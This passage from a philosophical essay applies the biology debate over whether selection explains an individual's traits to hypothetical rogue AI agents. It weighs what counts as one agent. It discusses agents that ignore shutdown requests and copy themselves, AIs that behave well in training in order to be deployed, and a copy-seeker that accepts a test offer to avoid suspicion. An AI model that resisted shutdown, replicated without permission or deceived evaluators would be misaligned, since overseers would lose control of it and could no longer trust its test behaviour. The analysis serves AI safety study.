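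Biologists need cumulative selection to explain an eye because nobody designed it and a single lucky mutation could not have produced it. But an operator can write all four dispositions into an agent's instructions in a few minutes, just as someone who knows the winning numbers could place all seven balls by hand. Training might also instil several of these dispositions together. An elaborate set of goals is therefore much weaker evidence of past selection in an agent than a complex organ is in an animal.

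Saved copies of earlier agents could help tell these histories apart. If selection built the combination one step at a time, some earlier agents should have had only some of the four dispositions, and they should have outlasted or outnumbered agents that lacked those dispositions. If an operator wrote all four into the instructions at once, the first rogue agent in the line would already have had all of them.

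## A family tree of copies: could this same agent have had another goal?

Buller's reply to Neander depends on the assumption that agent 62 could not have been a copy of a task-bound agent. Sober made the same assumption about organisms in 1995, in an argument about a very small family tree.

Each organism in the tree has a single parent and one of two traits, G or B. Selection favours G. Organism 2 has B and leaves no offspring. Organism 3 has G and leaves two, organisms 4 and 5, which also have G. Sober accepts that selection explains why organism 3 has two offspring and organism 2 has none. He denies that it explains why organism 4 has G rather than B. Birch sets out the reasoning in steps, which in slightly simpler words are:

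1. Selection for G over B helps explain why organism 4 has G rather than B only if organism 4 would have had B had selection favoured B.
2. Had selection favoured B, organism 3 would have left no offspring, or else offspring with the same traits as its actual ones.
3. So it is not true that organism 4 would have had B had selection favoured B.
4. So selection for G over B does not help explain why organism 4 has G rather than B.

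Step 2 relies on inheritance. Selection affects whether organism 3 reproduces and how often, but organism 3 can only pass on the trait it has. So under different selection, organism 4 would either still have had G or never have existed. Birch accepts this but disputes step 1, as the next section discusses.

### The parent that organism 4 had to have

Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2 alone. If selection had favoured B, organism 2 might have reproduced, and its offspring would have had B. Step 2 doesn't rule out that one of those offspring would have been organism 4, with a different parent and a different trait. Joel Pust noticed this and supplied the missing premise, that organism 4 must be the offspring of organism 3. With it, step 3 follows.

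The premise applies origin essentialism, which Saul Kripke defended in *Naming and Necessity*. Most people find it plausible in everyday cases. Suppose Ana wonders whether she could have been born to the couple next door. They might have had a daughter with the same looks and name, but it is natural to think that this daughter would have been someone else. Pust (2001), in *Natural Selection Explanation and Origin Essentialism*, suspects that people who disagree may be picturing the self as something non-physical that could have had another body. He adds that origin essentialism is harder to reject if it covers only organisms, which is all that evolutionary biology needs.

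Philosophers dispute the arguments for it, however, and the theory of natural selection doesn't use it. A biologist calculating how fast G will spread needs to know how many offspring each kind leaves and how reliably they inherit the trait. She never has to ask whether an organism in one possible history is the same individual as an organism in another.

### Matthen's missing mate

Mohan Matthen challenged Sober's assumption in 1999 with a case involving sexual reproduction. Neander had already hinted at the idea when she remarked that our ancestors could mate as they did only because they did not mate with creatures that selection had eliminated.

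Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions*, describes a simple version. An organism with two copies of a gene variant *b* might have mated with an organism with two copies of the rival variant *B*, but selection has removed the *BB* organism. It mates with another *bb* organism instead, and their offspring is *bb*. If selection had worked against *bb* organisms, the *BB* mate would have survived and the offspring would have been *Bb*. The two possible offspring share one parent, and Matthen asked what entitles Sober to say that they are different individuals. If they are the same individual, selection determined whether it was *bb* or *Bb*.

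In *Sex and selection* (2001), Tim Lewens replies that Matthen is treating an organism as a receptacle that could have held different genes, and asks what such a receptacle could be. If it is something abstract, such as the bare possibility of an organism, then single-parent organisms have receptacles too, and sex is irrelevant to the argument. If it is something concrete, the only candidates are the egg and the sperm. Selection can explain why a particular egg joined with a sperm carrying *b* rather than *B*, but Lewens denies that this fact about an egg explains why an organism has its traits.

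Pust also objects to the idea that sharing one parent is enough to make a child the same person. Suppose Ana's parents had never met and each had a child with someone else. If having one of Ana's parents made a child Ana, both children would have been Ana, even though they would have been two different people.

Single-parent organisms raise a similar difficulty. In the actual history, organisms 4 and 5 are both offspring of organism 3. So even if organism 4 couldn't have had a different parent, being the offspring of organism 3 isn't enough to make something organism 4.

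### Charlotte arrives at 9:30

Pust also points out that refuting origin essentialism would not establish the Positive View. Helgeson's paper centers on a similar idea. Before 2015, most participants in the debate believed that only Sober's side needed a theory about which individuals in different possible histories are the same, but Helgeson argues that the Positive View needs one too.

In his example, he arrives at work at 9:00 and says that he would have arrived at 9:30 if he had walked. Nobody asks how he knows that the man arriving at 9:30 would have been him, because the two histories are the same until that morning and his life continues unbroken from that shared past to either arrival. If he then claimed that waking up that morning explains why he arrived at 9:00 rather than 9:30, he would have to describe a history in which he dies in his sleep but still arrives at 9:30. He points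 to his colleague Charlotte in imaginary security footage and says that she is him. That explanation fails because Charlotte is obviously someone else.

Helgeson argues that a defender of the Positive View faces the same problem when pointing to an organism with trait B in another history and calling it organism 4. Continuity does not help. Selection works across generations, so the two histories separate before organism 4 exists, and nobody can trace the imagined organism back to a time when the real one was alive. The defender needs a sufficient condition, a set of facts that would guarantee that the imagined organism was organism 4. Helgeson finds none in the literature beyond a cryptic passage in Matthen. Accepting or rejecting origin essentialism does not provide one, because it states only a necessary condition for being a particular individual.

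Helgeson concludes only that neither side can win without saying what it means by "the same individual", not that Sober is right. Sober's side still seems to have the easier task for organisms. Most people already think that a child of different parents would have been a different child, and it is hard to think of any rule by which the offspring of organism 2 would have been organism 4.

Helgeson also suggests a way to reconcile the two sides. Defenders of the Positive View may have wanted to explain only why an organism has a trait, as people do when they ask why cats have sharp teeth, and not why it has that trait rather than another. The question about cats involves no other history in which the same cat has blunt teeth, so answering it may not require a theory of sameness. On this reading, the Positive View does not contradict Sober. In support, Helgeson notes that Neander and Nanay often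 play down the "rather than" clause or leave it out, though he counts Matthen and Birch as exceptions.

Reconciling the two views this way makes the Positive View a weaker claim. Anyone who thinks all explanation is contrastive will answer "Why does this cat have sharp teeth?" with "As opposed to what?" Helgeson leaves open whether the weaker claim would be enough for theories that rely on selection, such as those that explain what a mental state is about by what it evolved to do. It would not be enough for someone who wants to know why a rogue agent is copy-seeking rather than task-bound, because that question is contrastive.

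### What counts as one AI agent

An AI version of Sober's tree needs two shutdown policies. Under the first, the companies that own the servers shut down agents that have finished their work. Agent 2 is task-bound, so it is shut down before its task requires a copy. Agent 3 is copy-seeking, so it keeps working and starts two more copy-seeking agents, agent 4 on a server in Oslo and agent 5.

Suppose the companies had instead shut down any agent that tried to start a copy nobody had asked for. Agent 3 would have disappeared. Agent 2 would have lasted until its task required a second machine, and would then have started a task-bound copy on the same server in Oslo. Would that copy have been agent 4 with another goal?

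The answer depends on what "agent 4" refers to, which is much less clear for AI than for animals. In *The Pando Problem*, Kulveit observes that describing AIs as scheming or preserving their goals implies that some individual is doing it, and with a human, nobody needs to ask which individual that is. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) want courts to be able to identify which AI caused a harm, even though AIs can copy themselves, split and merge, and a "single" agent may already consist of many instances of several models. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* gives the hypothetical example of two different models that take turns in one conversation and are rewarded in training as a single player, so that they share a context and a reward but no weights.

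These writers mostly ask which processes belong to one AI, or how long one AI lasts. Sober's argument also requires a way to tell whether an agent in another possible history would have been this one. The next four subsections apply his argument to four possible meanings of "this agent", and the conclusions are this report's own.

### One running instance

In the opening question, "this agent" meant one instance. The copy in Oslo would have run on the same server as agent 4, but sharing a server is poor evidence that two agents are the same. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) note in *Where is the Mind?* that successive steps of one conversation can run in New York, Texas and California, and that a single processor can handle many conversations at once. If the server determined an agent's identity, agent 4 would become a different agent every time a company moved it to another server, and two unrelated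 agents on one server would be the same agent.

Identical weights don't make two agents the same agent either. Agents 4 and 5 have identical weights, but they are two instances. So agents 2 and 3 could still be different agents even if they ran on identical weights and differed only in their instructions.

We could define "agent 4" as whatever instance occupies that place in Oslo at noon on a certain day. Selection would then help explain why agent 4 was copy-seeking, but "agent 4" would name a place that different agents could fill, much like Lewens's abstract receptacle. Neander's best reply to Buller was likewise about a server that different agents could occupy.

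The Negative View therefore holds for a running instance. If the companies had chosen the other policy, agent 4 would never have started, and agent 2's copy would have been a different instance. Agent 62 also could not have been the copy of a task-bound agent, so Buller's assumption was sound.

This verdict assumes that agent 4 could not have existed without being started by agent 3, which some readers may find less convincing for software than for animals. An animal grows from its parents' cells, but starting an instance may involve little more than loading files. Suppose agent 3 chose at random between two instruction files when it started agent 4, one copy-seeking and one task-bound. It seems fair to say that agent 4 might have received the other file. Even so, the random choice would explain agent 4's goal, and shutting down other agents would not have changed its result.

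Step 2 of Sober's argument would fail if agent 3 read the companies' policy and wrote instructions for its copies to suit that policy. Agent 4 would then have the same maker under both policies but a different goal under each. Like a reading test that a school announces a year ahead, the policy would have worked by changing what agent 3 passed on. It would therefore help explain agent 4's goal even if the companies never shut down an agent.

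The answer does not depend on how long an instance lasts, which is also disputed. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to virtual entities bound to threads of memory, rather than to abstract models or hardware. According to Beckmann and Butlin, his view allows such an entity to survive a switch to another model mid-conversation. They disagree, because the new model receives the text so far but not the internal states that were guiding the conversation.

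When asked for a line to follow "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Anthropic's model Claude chose the rhyme "rabbit" before it started writing the line. If another model took over after the words "His hunger", it might end the line with "habit" instead, because it would not have received Claude's plan. This suggests that switching models can change an agent's goal even when its transcript is intact.

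Jonathan Birch defends the Positive View for organisms but is more sceptical about AI. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he thinks too little connects one step of a model's processing to the next for anything to persist through a conversation, so the lasting conversational partner is an illusion. They reply that by the 101st token (a word or piece of a word), the model Llama 3 70B is drawing on earlier tokens through 64,000 separate channels. Their reply is fairly persuasive about continuity within a conversation. But that continuity can only connect agent 4 to its own past, and agent 2's copy would have had a different past from the start.

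### A set of weights

People often speak of a model as the agent, as when they ask what Claude wants. A model's weights are a list of numbers, and changing any of the numbers would make it a different list. If those numbers alone make an agent copy-seeking, the same weights could not have been task-bound under any policy. This conclusion is firmer than the one for instances because it doesn't depend on where the weights came from. Two laboratories that arrived at exactly the same numbers would have the same weights in this sense.

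An agent's goal will often depend partly on its instructions, in which case the weights have no single goal. Beckmann and Butlin report that Chalmers rejects the view that the model is the individual, partly because a model's behaviour varies too much between contexts to fit one set of beliefs and desires. Selection could explain why 940 of the 1,000 instances using a given set of weights are copy-seeking. But that is a frequency, and the weights would be the same if only ten of the instances were copy-seeking.

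The phrase "the released model" can make this verdict look wrong. Suppose a company fine-tunes ten versions of a model, tests them and releases the one customers like best, which turns out to be copy-seeking. Under a different test, the released model would have been task-bound, but only because "the released model" would then have referred to another of the ten versions. Similarly, if someone else had won a race, the winner might have been taller, but the person who actually won would not have been. Pust says Sober uses "generation III" in this way, to refer to whichever organisms make up the third generation in a given history.

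### A character that runs on several models

An agent may also carry its identity in a file. Suppose a text file describes someone called Mara, with a way of talking and a long memory of past dealings. An agent that reads the file behaves as Mara. It can rent one company's model this week and another's the next, and its friends online may never notice.

Whether Mara could have had another goal depends on whether her goals are part of what makes her Mara. Beckmann and Butlin define a persona as a stable set of dispositions that people can interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. If copy-seeking is one of Mara's central values, a task-bound agent with her name and manner would be someone else, and selection could not have given Mara a different goal. But if Mara is only her name, voice and memories, she could easily have been task-bound.

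Some evidence supports each way of drawing the line between one agent and another. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can also make it hostile in conversations unrelated to code, which suggests that a character's values tend to change together. But Beckmann and Butlin cite an experiment in which a helpful assistant playing Voldemort still refused harmful requests, while a model that had taken on the role more deeply did not. The two behaved differently despite having the same name and manner, so these are weak evidence that two agents have the same goal.

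It is also uncertain how much of a character survives a change of model. Lu and colleagues, whose work Beckmann and Butlin summarise, had three openly available models play 275 roles and compared the models' internal activity. The main difference between roles ran from assistant-like ones, such as librarian, to strange ones, such as ghost. This difference was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92, but others varied from model to model. Mara might therefore still be recognisably helpful or strange after a move to another model but lose a more specific disposition such as copy-seeking.

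The broader of Beckmann and Butlin's two persona views treats all conversations in which a given model adopts a given persona as the activity of one mind, but it does not extend that mind to other models. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) expresses doubt that finding an internal switch for a trait such as flattery shows where one mind ends and another begins. The paper's subtitle refers to recognising an AI's character "without reidentification". In the same way, Mara's friends might correctly recognise her character in two agents even if those agents are not the same individual.

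Suppose we do count them as one, and define Mara by her name, voice and memories. Her file has two versions, one copy-seeking and one task-bound, and the companies shut down nearly every agent using the task-bound version. Selection then helps explain why Mara is copy-seeking rather than task-bound, as the Positive View requires, but only by changing which goal is more common among her copies. Mara already had both goals, in different copies, before the shutdowns, and Sober always accepted that selection can change how common each goal is.

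### A whole line of copies

The last and largest candidate is agent 3 together with all its copies, and their copies, which may be one agent that has spread across many machines. Biologists have made the same suggestion about plants and insects. Godfrey-Smith's *Philosophy of Biology* (2014) describes a 1977 article, "What Are Dandelions and Aphids?", in which Daniel Janzen argued that asexual reproduction is really growth. A dandelion seed formed without sex has the same genes as the plant it came from, so Janzen counted it as a new part of the same individual. Elsewhere, Godfrey-Smith distinguishes this scattered genetic individual from the physically independent plants that make it up. Kulveit's title refers to Pando, an aspen clone in Utah with around 47,000 trees.

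If every copy is faithful, counting the whole line as one agent changes little. Under the other policy, agent 3's line would have stopped growing, and agent 2's would have grown instead. Agent 3's line would still have been copy-seeking for as long as it lasted. Sober's step 2 works just as well with "grow" in place of "leave offspring".

The answer can change if copies sometimes differ from their makers. Suppose one task-bound agent starts a line that has 100 running agents after a month. Errors in copied instructions have made ten of them copy-seeking, and the other 90 are still task-bound. The same line can then end up mostly copy-seeking or entirely task-bound, depending on which agents the companies shut down. If they shut down 88 task-bound agents that have finished their work, ten of the remaining 12 agents, or 83 per cent, are copy-seeking. If they instead shut down all ten copy-seekers,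 the remaining 90 agents are all task-bound.

Helgeson's demand for a sufficient condition is easy to meet here. The line existed for a month before the two histories separated, so it has the same continuous past in both, as his commuter does. It also meets the requirement of origin essentialism, because the founder is the same in both histories. So for a line whose copies vary, selection can help explain why it is mostly copy-seeking rather than task-bound, even though no individual copy changed its goal in either history.

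This result depends on where we say a line ends. Janzen's test was genetic, and the nearest equivalent for AI would be identical weights. If the copy-seekers differ from the others only in their instructions, all 100 agents belong to one line under this test. If fine-tuning made them copy-seeking, their weights are different, so they count as a new individual that was copy-seeking from its first day. They would stay in the line if we defined it by its founder instead.

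A line also cannot be just the set of its members, because a set with different members is a different set. Pust makes this point about populations. If the line were just the set of agents that survived, each policy would have produced a different line, and we could not say that the same line might have had another goal. To say that, we have to treat the line as something that can gain and lose members, as a football club can replace its players and still be the same club.

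Even then, a line of copies may not be an agent. It has a goal in this report's sense only if it steers towards an outcome. Twelve copies could do that by sharing money and warning one another about shutdowns. If they compete for the same servers and never communicate, "the line wants copies" means only that most of its members want copies. Selection would still explain why most of them do, but together they would not form another agent with its own goal.

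This matters when people use the singular for a large group of copies. Suppose an investigator reports that a rogue agent running on 500 machines "has become better at avoiding notice". That could be because the companies found and shut down the careless copies, in which case selection explains the group's improvement. But to explain why one of the 500 is careful rather than careless, she will have to find out what it received from its maker and what has happened to it since.

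## A dark moth and a cancelled train: when a cause is relevant to a trait

Birch grants the rest of Sober's argument about the family tree, including origin essentialism, but rejects step 1. That step counts selection as relevant to organism 4's trait only if different selection would have given organism 4 the other trait. Birch thinks this is the wrong test of causal relevance.

The general form of the test uses four letters. C is something that actually happened, and C* is an alternative to it. E is the actual outcome, and E* is the outcome that the question contrasts with it. The test is then:

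> C rather than C* helps explain E rather than E* only if E* would have occurred had C* occurred.

This test works well in ordinary cases. A frosty night rather than a mild one helps explain why a pond is frozen rather than liquid, because after a mild night it would have been liquid. Birch finds the test, or something very close to it, in the work of every recent defender of the Negative View. Pust, for instance, wrote in 2004 that anyone who cites selection to explain an individual's trait presupposes that some change in selection would have given that same individual a different trait. Witteveen notes that a few defenders instead ask whether different selection would have made the individual more likely to have B than A. The difference doesn't matter for the arguments below.

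### Two causes that are each enough

In Birch's first counterexample, a traveller wants to get from London to Paris, but there are leaves on the line in London and the train drivers in Paris are on strike. Anyone explaining why he is stuck in London would mention both. But if only one of these problems had been fixed, the other would still have stopped him, so neither cause passes the test. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined, meaning that each of two causes would have been enough to bring it about.

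The second counterexample is a dark moth, M, which inherited its colour from parents that both had the dark version of the gene. Their genes are obviously part of why M is dark rather than pale. But suppose selection against pale moths was so strong that none lived long enough to breed. If M's parents had been pale, M would not have been pale, because it would never have existed. The test therefore implies that the parents' genes are irrelevant to M's colour, which Birch considers absurd.

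The two cases have the same structure:

| What differs from the actual history | The traveller | The moth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | In London | Dark |
| Only the first cause (no leaves; pale parents) | In London | Never exists |
| Only the second cause (no strike; selection favours pale moths) | In London | Never exists, or is dark |
| Both causes | In Paris | Pale |

In each case, the alternative outcome needs both of two changes. Birch points out that the test fails in this way whenever an organism has inherited a trait and selection would have stopped parents with the alternative trait from breeding. This happens often in nature.

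It doesn't follow that selection helps explain M's colour. A test that wrongly excludes the parents' genes might still correctly exclude selection. Birch accepts this, so he looks for a better test and tries to show that selection passes it.

### Working back from the outcome that did not happen

Birch takes his test from *Depth*, a 2008 book by the philosopher Michael Strevens. Instead of changing a cause and asking what would have followed, Strevens starts from the alternative outcome and asks what would have had to be different. To explain why E happened rather than E*, his procedure is roughly:

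1. Give a true account of why E happened.
2. Give an account of how E* could have happened that is true except for certain changes. Strevens calls the events that it leaves out "switching events".
3. Check that each switching event appears in the first account, as something that made a difference to E.
4. Make sure that the second account is the most plausible story of how E* could have happened.

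Witteveen repeats Strevens's example of explaining why Rasputin's killers drowned him rather than throwing him into a volcano. The account of the drowning and the account of the volcano both include the murder. There was a river nearby and no volcano, and the volcano account has to reverse both facts, so together they explain the contrast. The procedure also gives the right answer about the traveller. In the most plausible story in which he reaches Paris, the line is clear and the drivers are not on strike, so the leaves and the strike both count as relevant.

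Birch then applies the procedure to a population of organisms that each have one parent and two genes. One gene comes in versions A and a, the other in versions B and b, so an organism can be AB, Ab, aB or ab. The first organism is AB. AB organisms are fitter than Ab and aB ones, so mutants die out, and three generations later every organism is still AB. The question is why one of them, organism 6, is AB rather than ab.

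For organism 6 to be ab, both mutations would have had to occur in its line of ancestors. But under the actual selection pressures, an ancestor with one mutation would have died without passing it on, and organism 6 would never have existed. Birch's alternative story therefore changes the selection pressures as well, so that Ab organisms do well in one generation and ab organisms in the next. Since selection had to change, it counts as part of the explanation of why organism 6 is AB rather than ab. If Birch is right, this example refutes the Negative View.

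Birch thinks selection is relevant to only some traits. It is typically relevant when the actual trait is common, selection works strongly against forms between that trait and the alternative, and the alternative could not plausibly have arisen without those forms. Examples may include why a particular bat has fur rather than feathers, or why an insect looks like a stick rather than a leaf. Birch thinks these conditions are especially likely to hold when we ask why an organism suits one environment rather than another, because selection in an environment more or less by definition works against mutations that make organisms less suited to it. Selection could then explain why the chameleon fits its surroundings so well, which is why Birch cared about the dispute.

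His own example may not meet the third condition, though. Both mutations could have occurred at organism 6's birth, making it ab with an AB parent, without any change in selection. Suppose each mutation occurs in one birth out of 1,000. The chance of both occurring at organism 6's birth is one in a million. The chance of one occurring at its grandparent's birth and the other at its parent's birth is also one in a million, but that scenario requires different selection as well, so the simpler one seems at least as plausible.

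This objection is much weaker for a long history. Over 1,000 births in one line, each mutation has about a 63 per cent chance of occurring at least once, so the chance that both occur is about 40 per cent. It is then far more plausible that they build up gradually than that they appear together, but this requires that selection not remove the first before the second arrives. Birch's argument is therefore more convincing for the bat than for organism 6.

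Strevens's third step raises another difficulty, because it requires selection to have made a difference to organism 6's being AB. The deaths of some mutants elsewhere in the population may not have made a difference. They would have if, for example, they left more food for organism 6's ancestors. Birch doesn't say how selection meets this requirement, but an argument about scarce resources, discussed below, could help him.

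### What the question takes for granted

Witteveen replies that Birch has overlooked what a contrastive question assumes. Asking why M is dark rather than pale assumes that M exists, just as the question about Thom's eyes assumes that Thom exists. A history without M therefore cannot help answer the question about M.

This removes the absurd result about the parents' genes. That result came from the second row of the table, in which pale parents leave no moth. If we consider only histories in which M exists, pale parents give a pale M and dark parents give a dark one, so the parents' genes pass the test. Selection fails it because, if selection had favoured pale moths and nothing else had changed, M's dark parents would have had either no offspring or dark offspring.

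We can check this by imagining that a few moths survive by luck. If M's parents had been pale and had survived despite selection against pale moths, M would have been pale. If selection had favoured pale moths but M's dark parents had survived anyway, M would still have been dark. So given that M exists, its colour depends on its parents' genes and not on selection.

Witteveen also denies, less convincingly, that the moth case is overdetermined. He says that "M is not pale" could mean either that M exists and is dark or that M does not exist. Selection alone cannot make M dark, and pale parents alone cannot prevent M from existing, so neither outcome has two sufficient causes. But Birch could simply mean that there is no pale M, for either reason. Dark parents are enough to ensure that, and so is selection that kills every pale moth before it breeds. Witteveen therefore still needs his point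 about what the question assumes.

That point doesn't rescue the test in the train case, since the traveller exists whether or not he reaches Paris. Witteveen allows that the train case may be a problem for the general test but denies that it is a problem for the Negative View. He offers a revised test for selection that sets aside any second cause. Under this test, selection for A over B helps explain why an organism has A rather than B only if the organism would have existed with B if selection had favoured B and no independent factor had caused it to exist with A. He argues that selection still fails the test, because M's dark parents would have had either no offspring or dark offspring.

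Birch could object that the revised test should also set aside the parents' dark genes, just as it sets aside the leaves when we ask about the strike. M would then have had pale parents in a world that favoured pale moths, and would have been pale. Witteveen can answer that dark parents do not guarantee that M exists, so they are not the kind of factor his test removes. But this answer again depends on treating M's existence separately from its colour, so the revised test does not give the Negative View much independent support.

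Witteveen replies in a similar way about organism 6, accepting Strevens's procedure but arguing that it favours the Negative View. When we ask the question, we assume that organism 6 exists and is either AB or ab, so a switching event must make a difference between those two. The mutations do, but the change in selection only allows organism 6 to exist. As before, if ancestors with the mutations had survived by luck, organism 6 could have been ab under the actual selection pressures. If only selection had changed, organism 6 would have been AB or would not have existed.

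A reviewer of Witteveen's paper suggested that selection might still belong in a more inclusive explanation, since organism 6 could not have had its trait unless it existed. Witteveen replies that this could mean two separate explanations, with selection explaining why organism 6 exists and mutation and inheritance explaining why it is AB. Sober's side already accepts both. It could also mean a single explanation that accounts for organism 6's existence while taking it for granted, which Witteveen considers incoherent.

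Still, Strevens's four steps do not include the restriction that a change counts only if it matters once the individual exists. Witteveen adds it because of how he understands the question. A hiking example shows the difference this makes. Two paths lead to a mountain hut, but a bridge on the western path is down. Lena, who doesn't know this, tosses a coin, takes the eastern path and reaches the hut. Why did she reach it by the eastern path rather than the western one?

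On Witteveen's approach, the coin explains Lena's route. The bridge explains why nobody arrives from the west, but among the histories in which Lena reaches the hut, the coin alone determines which way she came. On Birch's approach, we try to describe Lena arriving from the west and find that both the coin and the bridge have to be different. It is useful for Lena to know that she would have turned back at the bridge if she had gone that way. But the coin seems a better explanation of her own route, because a working bridge would not have changed it.

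Cheng sides with Witteveen against Birch, and reports that McLoone does too. Helgeson objects instead that Birch never says what would make the imagined ab organism the same individual as organism 6. Witteveen finds this objection puzzling, since Birch accepts his opponents' assumptions about identity. Helgeson has a point, but it counts against Witteveen as well as Birch. When Witteveen says that mutations could have made organism 6 ab, he too assumes that the ab organism would have been organism 6.

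### The uncle who had to die

Seven years before Birch, Nanay offered a more direct argument for the Positive View in *Can Cumulative Selection Explain Adaptation?* (2005). He imagines an environment that can support only 100 organisms. All of them have trait B until a mutation produces trait A, which is fitter and eventually takes over. One organism, x, inherited A from her mother. Her uncle had B and died.

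Nanay thinks Sober would have been right if food had been unlimited, because the uncle's death would then have been irrelevant. But food was scarce, so the deaths of her rivals made the mother more likely to survive. Selection explains why organisms with B died, their deaths help explain why the mother survived, and her survival helps explain why x has A. Nanay concludes that selection helps explain why x has A.

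Nanay considers the objection that the same reasoning would apply to a trait C that x's mother also had but that selection did not favour. He answers that the deaths of organisms with B do not make organisms with C more likely to survive, unless A and C tend to go together. This is true of organisms with C in general, but x's mother had both traits, and the deaths helped her survive. If her survival helps explain why x has A, it should also help explain why x has C. Nanay's argument therefore seems to prove too much, like the earlier argument that linked an appendix to a thumb.

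In *What can natural selection explain?*, Stegmann asked whether x would have had B instead of A if her mother had died young. She would not, because she would never have been born. Nanay responded in 2010 by building the contrast into his argument, so that x's having A *rather than B* depends on her mother surviving and having A. Witteveen, who credits Stegmann and Helgeson with the point, explains that this fails because x would then have had B if her mother had died, when in fact she would not have existed.

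In a 2013 reply, Helgeson argued that Nanay's argument doesn't address Sober's claim. This seems fair, since Nanay asks why there is an organism x with trait A, whereas Sober took x's existence as given. Stegmann argues that selection can explain one kind of fact about an individual's traits, as well as frequencies and survival. He distinguishes this kind of fact from a closely related one.

Nanay's argument may be more useful to Birch than on its own. When resources are scarce, the deaths of rivals can make a difference to whether an organism's ancestors survive. Selection is then part of the true account of how the organism got its trait, as Strevens's third step requires.

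### Copy-seeking or accepting shutdown

Suppose a company has room for 100 agents and once a day asks each to shut down. Some accept and stop before making any copies. Others are copy-seeking, so they ignore the request and copy themselves into the freed places. Agent 20 started in one of these places as a copy of agent 19. Why does agent 20 seek copies rather than accept shutdown?

The simple test gives the same odd result here as for the moth. If agent 19 had accepted shutdown, agent 20 would never have existed, so the test implies that agent 19's goal is irrelevant to agent 20's. Witteveen's reading corrects this by taking agent 20's existence as given. What agent 19 passed on then helps explain agent 20's goal. The removal of agents that accepted shutdown does not, because if the company had removed the agents that refused, agent 20 would either have sought copies anyway or never have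 existed.

The result of Strevens's procedure depends on how agent 20 could have come to accept shutdown. If its goal comes from a line in its instructions, agent 19 could have left that line out by mistake. Agent 20 would then have started, accepted the next shutdown request and stopped. Agents that accept shutdown leave no copies, but an agent that does not accept it can still produce one that does. This mistake requires no change in selection, so Strevens's procedure and Witteveen's test both imply that the instructions explain the goal and selection does not.

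The verdicts differ if the goal comes from weights that every agent in the line copied exactly, checking each copy for errors. Suppose someone fine-tuned the line's first agent to seek copies, and nobody could have altered the weights after that. Agent 20 would accept shutdown only if that person had fine-tuned the first agent differently. But under the company's actual policy, the first agent would then have stopped on its first day, and agent 20 would never have existed. In the most plausible story where agent 20 accepts shutdown, the policy is therefore different too, perhaps allowing agents that accept shutdown to keep running and copy themselves for their work.

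On Birch's approach, both the fine-tuning and selection then help explain why agent 20 is copy-seeking rather than willing to accept shutdown. On Witteveen's approach, only the fine-tuning does, because the new policy merely allows agent 20 to exist. Both conclusions assume that a copy with the same line of makers but different weights could still have been agent 20.

Birch's verdict depends on the premise that whatever had to be different for the alternative to occur belongs in the explanation, even if it affects only whether the agent exists. Witteveen's depends on the premise that the explanation can include only what makes a difference once the agent's existence is given. Witteveen's premise suits an engineer who has found agent 20 running and wants to know where its goal came from. She could learn that the company removed every agent that accepted shutdown and still not know whether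 the goal came from agent 20's weights or its instructions.

Even if we accept Birch's premise, it should apply less often to AI agents than to animals. Bats could not have gone from fur to feathers in one generation, so any plausible story in which a bat has feathers involves a long history of different selection. But an agent's goal can change when someone edits one line of its instructions or fine-tunes its weights. If either could have happened just before the agent started, the most plausible story in which it has a different goal involves the same history of selection.

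## A sieve for coloured balls: selection for copying and what the agent wants

In the dispute over agent 20, everyone knew that it sought copies. An investigator will often know less, perhaps only that an agent comes from a long line of agents that copied themselves frequently. It doesn't follow that this agent wants copies too, and a toy that Sober once described helps explain why.

The toy contains large red balls, medium yellow ones and small green ones. Disks with holes divide the inside into levels, and the holes get smaller towards the bottom. If someone turns the toy upside down, shakes it, turns it upright and shakes it again, the red balls stay at the top, the yellow ones settle in the middle and the green ones reach the bottom. Every ball at the bottom is green, but they got there because they are small, and a small red ball would have fallen just as far.

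Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, describes this as the difference between selection for a trait and selection of a trait. There is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection of a trait if organisms that have it are fitter on average, for whatever reason. If reaching the bottom counts as success, the toy produces selection for smallness and, with it, selection of greenness.

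### Three agents that copy themselves equally often

Suppose 1,000 agents are running on rented servers. A hundred of them want copies of themselves. Another hundred want money, and they make copies because each copy can take on paid work. Another hundred follow an old instruction to stay available to a customer, and they make copies in case some of their machines fail. Every agent with one of these goals starts one copy a week, and each copy has the same goal as the agent that made it. The other 700 agents make no copies, and nobody shuts any agent down.

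After five weeks, there are 3,200 agents of each of the three kinds. Agents that copy themselves have grown from 30 to 93 per cent of the population, so selection for copying has been strong. But the three goals are still equally common, because none of them led to more copies than the others. If someone picks one of these 9,600 agents at random and infers from its ancestors' success that it wants copies, they have a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

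The three goals differ somewhat from the colours of the balls, because wanting money causes an agent to copy itself, whereas green paint doesn't help a ball fall. By Sober's definition, there was selection for all three goals, since each led to more copies than the goals of the 700 other agents did. A closer comparison is with three small balls, one moulded at that size, one filed down and one worn down by use. All three fall through the same holes, so we can't tell from their position at the bottom how they became small.

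Selection can separate the three goals only when circumstances make the agents behave differently. Suppose a server company offers every agent a machine that never fails and more money than any further copies could earn, on the condition that it stops copying itself. The money-seeking agents accept for the pay and the agents with the old instruction accept for the machine, but the copy-seekers refuse. After another five weeks, there are 102,400 copy-seekers and still 3,200 of each of the other two kinds. The copy-seekers' share has risen from 31 per cent to about 94 per cent, and there is now selection for wanting copies rather than money or availability.

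Other circumstances would favour other goals. If paid work became scarce and the companies evicted every agent that fell behind on its rent, the money-seekers might do best, because they would stop making copies that lost money.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes a similar point about training, though it concerns patterns of computation that gain or lose influence inside one AI rather than natural selection among agents. Three kinds of motivation could earn the highest possible reward in training. An AI might want the reward itself, or influence over how the deployed model behaves. It might want something else in the long run, such as power, and behave well in training so that its developers deploy it. Or it might have a mix of narrower aims, such as passing whatever tests it meets.

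Developers could tell some of these motivations apart by credibly offering a high reward for harmful behaviour. An AI that wants reward would accept, while one that wants to keep its influence would refuse because accepting would prompt the developers to retrain it. An investigator could likewise test a single agent by offering it the server company's contract, without waiting for selection to act, but a copy-seeker that recognised the test might accept to avoid suspicion.

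A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, compares these motivations to human ones. Curiosity, a taste for risk and the desire for children all helped some of our ancestors, but they lead people to live very different lives today. The follow-up also acknowledges that the model leaves out an AI's own reflection on what it wants, which may matter more than selection.

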